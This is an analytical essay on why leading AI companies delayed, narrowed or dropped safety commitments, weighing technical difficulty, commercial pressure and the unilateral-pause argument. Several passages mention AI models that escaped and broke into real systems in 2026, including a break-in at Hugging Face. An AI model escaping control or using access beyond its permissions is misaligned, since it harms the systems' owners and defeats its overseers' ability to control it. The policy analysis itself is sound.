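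The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success because so few people finished. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. More practised users might also have got more out of the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

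Tests on a computer produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A company that wanted to know whether its model had crossed a threshold could find support for either conclusion.

The laboratory results also came too late to inform Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants could use that model, but Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after the decision. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the trial. According to METR, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, whereas this trial took a team of four more than a year.

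The biology trial was published about six months after the release of the models it tested, which is fast by the standards of medical research. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports a median lag of 21 months for randomised trials. Yet a September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), still cited the biology trial, which tested mid-2025 models, as evidence about laboratory work.

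However, ambiguous evidence is a weak excuse for missing safeguards. In METR's post, someone who helped run the trial argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good filters take months to develop. The writer also thinks the trial should have happened earlier. It cost $1.9 million, and the main obstacle was finding skilled people to run it.

### Security that takes years

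In 2024 RAND listed urgent measures for protecting model weights that leading companies had not fully put in place. The measures included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running programs to detect insider threats. RAND thought companies could put most of them in place within about a year if they made it a priority.

Stopping state hackers is a different sort of task:

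| Level | Some of what it requires | RAND's judgment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 | Isolated storage for weights, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers of security | Much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than at lower levels |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Not yet possible; could take around five years and would probably need help from national security agencies |

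The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these levels, so a company that promises "SL4" is promising something that specialists don't agree how to build. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

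Most work on SL5 is collective. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a cross-industry task force of about 40 people that aimed to give US companies the option of SL5 within three years. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5.

By August 2026, part of the problem had shifted from developing the technology to the commercial cost of using it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could already build SL5 centres for running finished models, using proven technology. These would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of people and constantly updates its models could not run its main business that way. The design also doesn't cover training and research, where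 many employees need to work with new models.

The case for difficulty is therefore strong for SL4 and SL5 but much weaker for the measures that RAND thought companies could finish within a year.

### Surprise and ordinary delay

Companies might also have been late because dangerous capabilities arrived sooner than they had planned for. Their own forecasts don't support this very well.

| Forecast | What happened |
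|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023: the ASL-3 rules might become relevant within a year or two | They did after 20 months |
| OpenAI, April 2025: its models were "on the cusp" of posing severe risks | It treated a model as High three months later |
| OpenAI, November 2025: its models would soon reach High in cybersecurity | One did less than three months later |
| Anthropic, February 2026: automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027 | It announced that it had met the threshold in November 2026 |

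Outsiders had more reason to be surprised. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Before the update, even the group's forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In the laboratory trial, however, experts expected AI to help far more than it did.

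Large projects usually run late. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5 percent of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their schedule. AI companies look normal or better by that standard, though many of their promises required much less work than building a dam or a railway.

Ordinary delay explains only some of the failures, however. Companies delivered six of the 16 promises late and postponed one, but they narrowed or withdrew the other nine, so they no longer owe what they first promised. A high rate of overruns also doesn't show that planners made honest mistakes. Flyvbjerg blames both optimism and planners who knowingly understate costs to get a project approved, so his baseline already includes the effects of commercial or political pressure.

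### Revenue and launch dates

Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and that the company had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. That revenue amounts to nearly $8 billion every six weeks. Delaying one model puts only part of it at risk, since customers keep paying for older models, but a pause of a year or more could make the spending commitments impossible to meet.

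OpenAI may be under more commercial pressure. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its adjusted operating loss reportedly exceeded its revenue in the third quarter. A company in that position needs investors, and new models help attract them.

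Rivals' release schedules also matter. OpenAI tested GPT-4o within a week and launched it the day before Google's 2024 developer conference. During the laboratory trial, METR counted four leading models released in eight weeks. At that pace, a company can delay a release only briefly before it falls behind.

Commercial pressure can also favor safety. If customers used Claude or ChatGPT to build a weapon, the company that made it would suffer badly, so it has a business reason to filter dangerous requests. It has much less reason to pay for protections that customers never see.

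### What staff said in 2026

Several employees criticised their companies publicly in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade, but judged the current models low-risk.

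David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Employees who stayed were also concerned. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

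These accounts are good evidence that people with inside knowledge thought their companies were moving too fast, but weaker evidence about the reason. Someone who calls a culture "broken" has not said whether managers rejected a safeguard because of its cost.

Holden Karnofsky, who defends his company, Anthropic, gave the most specific testimony about incentives. He described pressure to find that its models had not crossed the thresholds that could force a pause. In his account, the commercial cost of a pause bore directly on a safety judgment.

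In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They evidently thought the companies needed outside help to slow down.

### If only one company stops

The argument against one company stopping alone depends on how easily an attacker can switch to another company's model. Karnofsky also thought that the leader in a race can most credibly propose ending it, so a company might do more for an agreed slowdown by staying ahead than by stopping alone.

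This argument is persuasive for misuse but much less so for accidents. Suppose three companies each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance of at least one accident in a given year is about 2.97 percent. If one company stops and the other two continue, the chance falls to 1.99 percent, about a third lower. The break-ins by escaped models in 2026 were accidents of this kind.

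A company that sincerely believes the argument will often behave like one that uses it as cover for making money. Some actions should still distinguish the sincere company. It would take every precaution that works without its rivals' cooperation and say openly when competition had led it to accept more risk. It would also support binding rules that cost it money, and stop if its rivals did.

Williams and Freund, who accept that the collective problem is real, wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own argument implied it should. Anthropic has since published policy proposals, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legal limits on the pace of AI development. These steps are consistent with sincere belief, but rules that slow every company can also protect the leading ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's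 plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

### What each explanation predicts

| Question | The work was too hard | Sales came first | Stopping alone seemed pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do revisions mostly loosen promises? | The hardest ones, while others tighten | Yes, wherever promises are costly | Only promises that rivals have not matched |
| Do revisions come just before launches? | No, they follow new evidence | Yes | No, they follow what rivals do |
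| Which measures were late? | Those nobody knew how to build | Known but costly ones | Those that work only if rivals join in |
| Do unready companies wait? | Yes | Rarely and briefly | Only when ahead, or when rivals wait too |
| Do companies under similar pressure differ? | Little, on the hardest measures | Little | Mainly by how far ahead they are |

The companies loosened their policies on balance in eight of twelve revisions. If they had simply been learning, some early guesses should have turned out too strict and others too lax, and the revisions would have been split more evenly between loosening and tightening. However, this pattern alone cannot rule out honest error, because a company that was too optimistic at the start would also mostly loosen its policy.

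The content of the changes is more useful evidence of their causes. OpenAI dropped its promise of independent audits, though such audits needed no scientific advance, and Google DeepMind removed numbers from its thresholds. Rivals' behaviour is a poor explanation for either change, but a much better one for Anthropic's decision to give up its promise to pause. Anthropic said it could instead have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

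Companies published at least four of the twelve revisions in the eight days before they released a model. Anthropic published version 2.0 of its safety policy a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and version 2.2 eight days before Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework a day before an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, and OpenAI rewrote its framework a day before it released o3. If each company released a notable model every two months, one or two of the twelve revisions would fall in such a window by chance.

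Four cases suggest commercial pressure, but the sample is small and some of the dates have other explanations. Google DeepMind, for example, also had a summit deadline six days later. Only Anthropic's version 2.2 clearly relaxed a requirement that the coming model was about to trigger. OpenAI did something similar without a revision when it published its narrower reading of the misalignment rule on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. These two cases fit commercial pressure best. Anthropic's version 3.0, its largest retreat, was not tied to a launch in this way.

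**Known or unknown measures.** The 16 late, postponed, narrowed or withdrawn promises divide roughly as follows:

| What stood in the way | Promises |
|---|---|
| No unsolved scientific problem (9) | Anthropic's three-monthly tests, both the late round and the later change of interval; its filters for contractors; Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro; xAI's framework and its honesty limit; OpenAI's computing power for superalignment, its independent audits, and its safeguards while developing a Critical model |
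| At least partly an unsolved problem (7) | Anthropic's definition of ASL-4, its security against insiders, its secure research environment, its testing of alignment methods, and its promise to pause until protections were ready; OpenAI's misalignment safeguards and its updated framework |

Some of these could go in either row. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra involved new engineering, but the company believed that protections it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic knew how to pause but not how to build the protections that would have let it resume.

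Difficulty therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since companies knew how to keep more than half of these promises. But when a company knew how to keep a promise and didn't, expense was not necessarily the reason. Anthropic already had the filters it failed to run on contractors' chats, and it may have overlooked them. Mistakes like this can happen without commercial incentives, although a company in a hurry will probably make more of them.

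There is little public sign that any of the three main companies delayed a leading model before August 2026 because its safeguards were unfinished. OpenAI then paused training twice and held back Astra, and Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own. It is debatable whether a few weeks is significant, but both companies waited without an agreement that their rivals would do the same.

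This is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. OpenAI accepted delays to its largest training run and the extra cost of monitoring its models. Anthropic delayed its model while it was preparing to sell shares, when bad news about products is especially unwelcome. But both companies acted only after models had broken into real systems. By then, continuing could have lost them customers and led to regulation, so a company that cared only about profit might also have paused briefly.

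Companies under similar pressures behaved quite differently. Anthropic published a detailed account of its ASL-3 safeguards on the day they took effect, while xAI released a model that exceeded a limit the company had set a week earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed down over cybersecurity, while Anthropic argued that it did not need to.

The commercial explanation fits Google least well. Google can pay for AI from its advertising business and depends less on new investors than OpenAI or Anthropic do, yet it made the least specific promises of the three. A company's need for money evidently does not determine what its leaders choose to do.

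### Two cases compared

OpenAI promised computing power for superalignment, and Anthropic promised ASL-4 security. Each company dropped its promise before the work was done, but the obstacles were very different.

| Question | OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Anthropic's ASL-4 security |
|---|---|---|
| Was the promise loosened? | Never formally; managers refused requests for chips and then closed the team | Yes, openly, from a requirement to a recommendation for the industry |
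| Did this happen just before a launch? | The team closed around the launch of GPT-4o, but the shortage began months earlier | No clear link to a launch |
| Was the measure known? | Yes, the chips existed | Only partly; experts disagreed about what SL4 requires |
| Did the company accept delay? | It did not slow other work to free enough chips | It removed the duty to wait, then chose a six-week delay for other safeguards |
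| Did other companies differ? | None of the others covered here made a comparable promise | No; Google also recommends SL4 without binding itself to it |

The superalignment case points strongly to competition for resources inside OpenAI. The argument about acting alone doesn't explain it, because research on controlling advanced AI is useful even if every rival carries on, and OpenAI could have shared the results with them. OpenAI's leaders may have come to think other safety work was more valuable, but that would better explain closing the team than leaving it short of chips while it was still working.

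The ASL-4 case gives much more support to difficulty and the argument about acting alone. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has promised SL4 unconditionally, RAND expected it to be very disruptive, and one company's security achieves less if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic also said it had made its ASL-3 promise work "at reasonable costs", which suggests that it did not abandon safeguards merely because they cost something.

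Even with security, commercial pressure is hard to rule out as part of the explanation. Karnofsky objected that Anthropic could not reach the higher security levels soon and also keep pace with its rivals. When a company calls a measure infeasible, it often means infeasible at the speed it wants to go. For security, the technical difficulty and the commercial disadvantage are largely the same thing, because the main drawback of isolating a model is that staff and customers can do less with it.

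The evidence also cannot show whether a company that continued alongside its rivals did so for safety or for money. Telling these motives apart would require a situation in which they lead to different actions, such as a binding agreement among rivals to stop, or a law that costs the leading companies more than the rest. No such agreement exists yet. Internal records would also help, particularly records of who asked for a safeguard, what it would have cost and why managers refused. Outsiders have similar information only about the superalignment team, and most of it comes from six anonymous sources.
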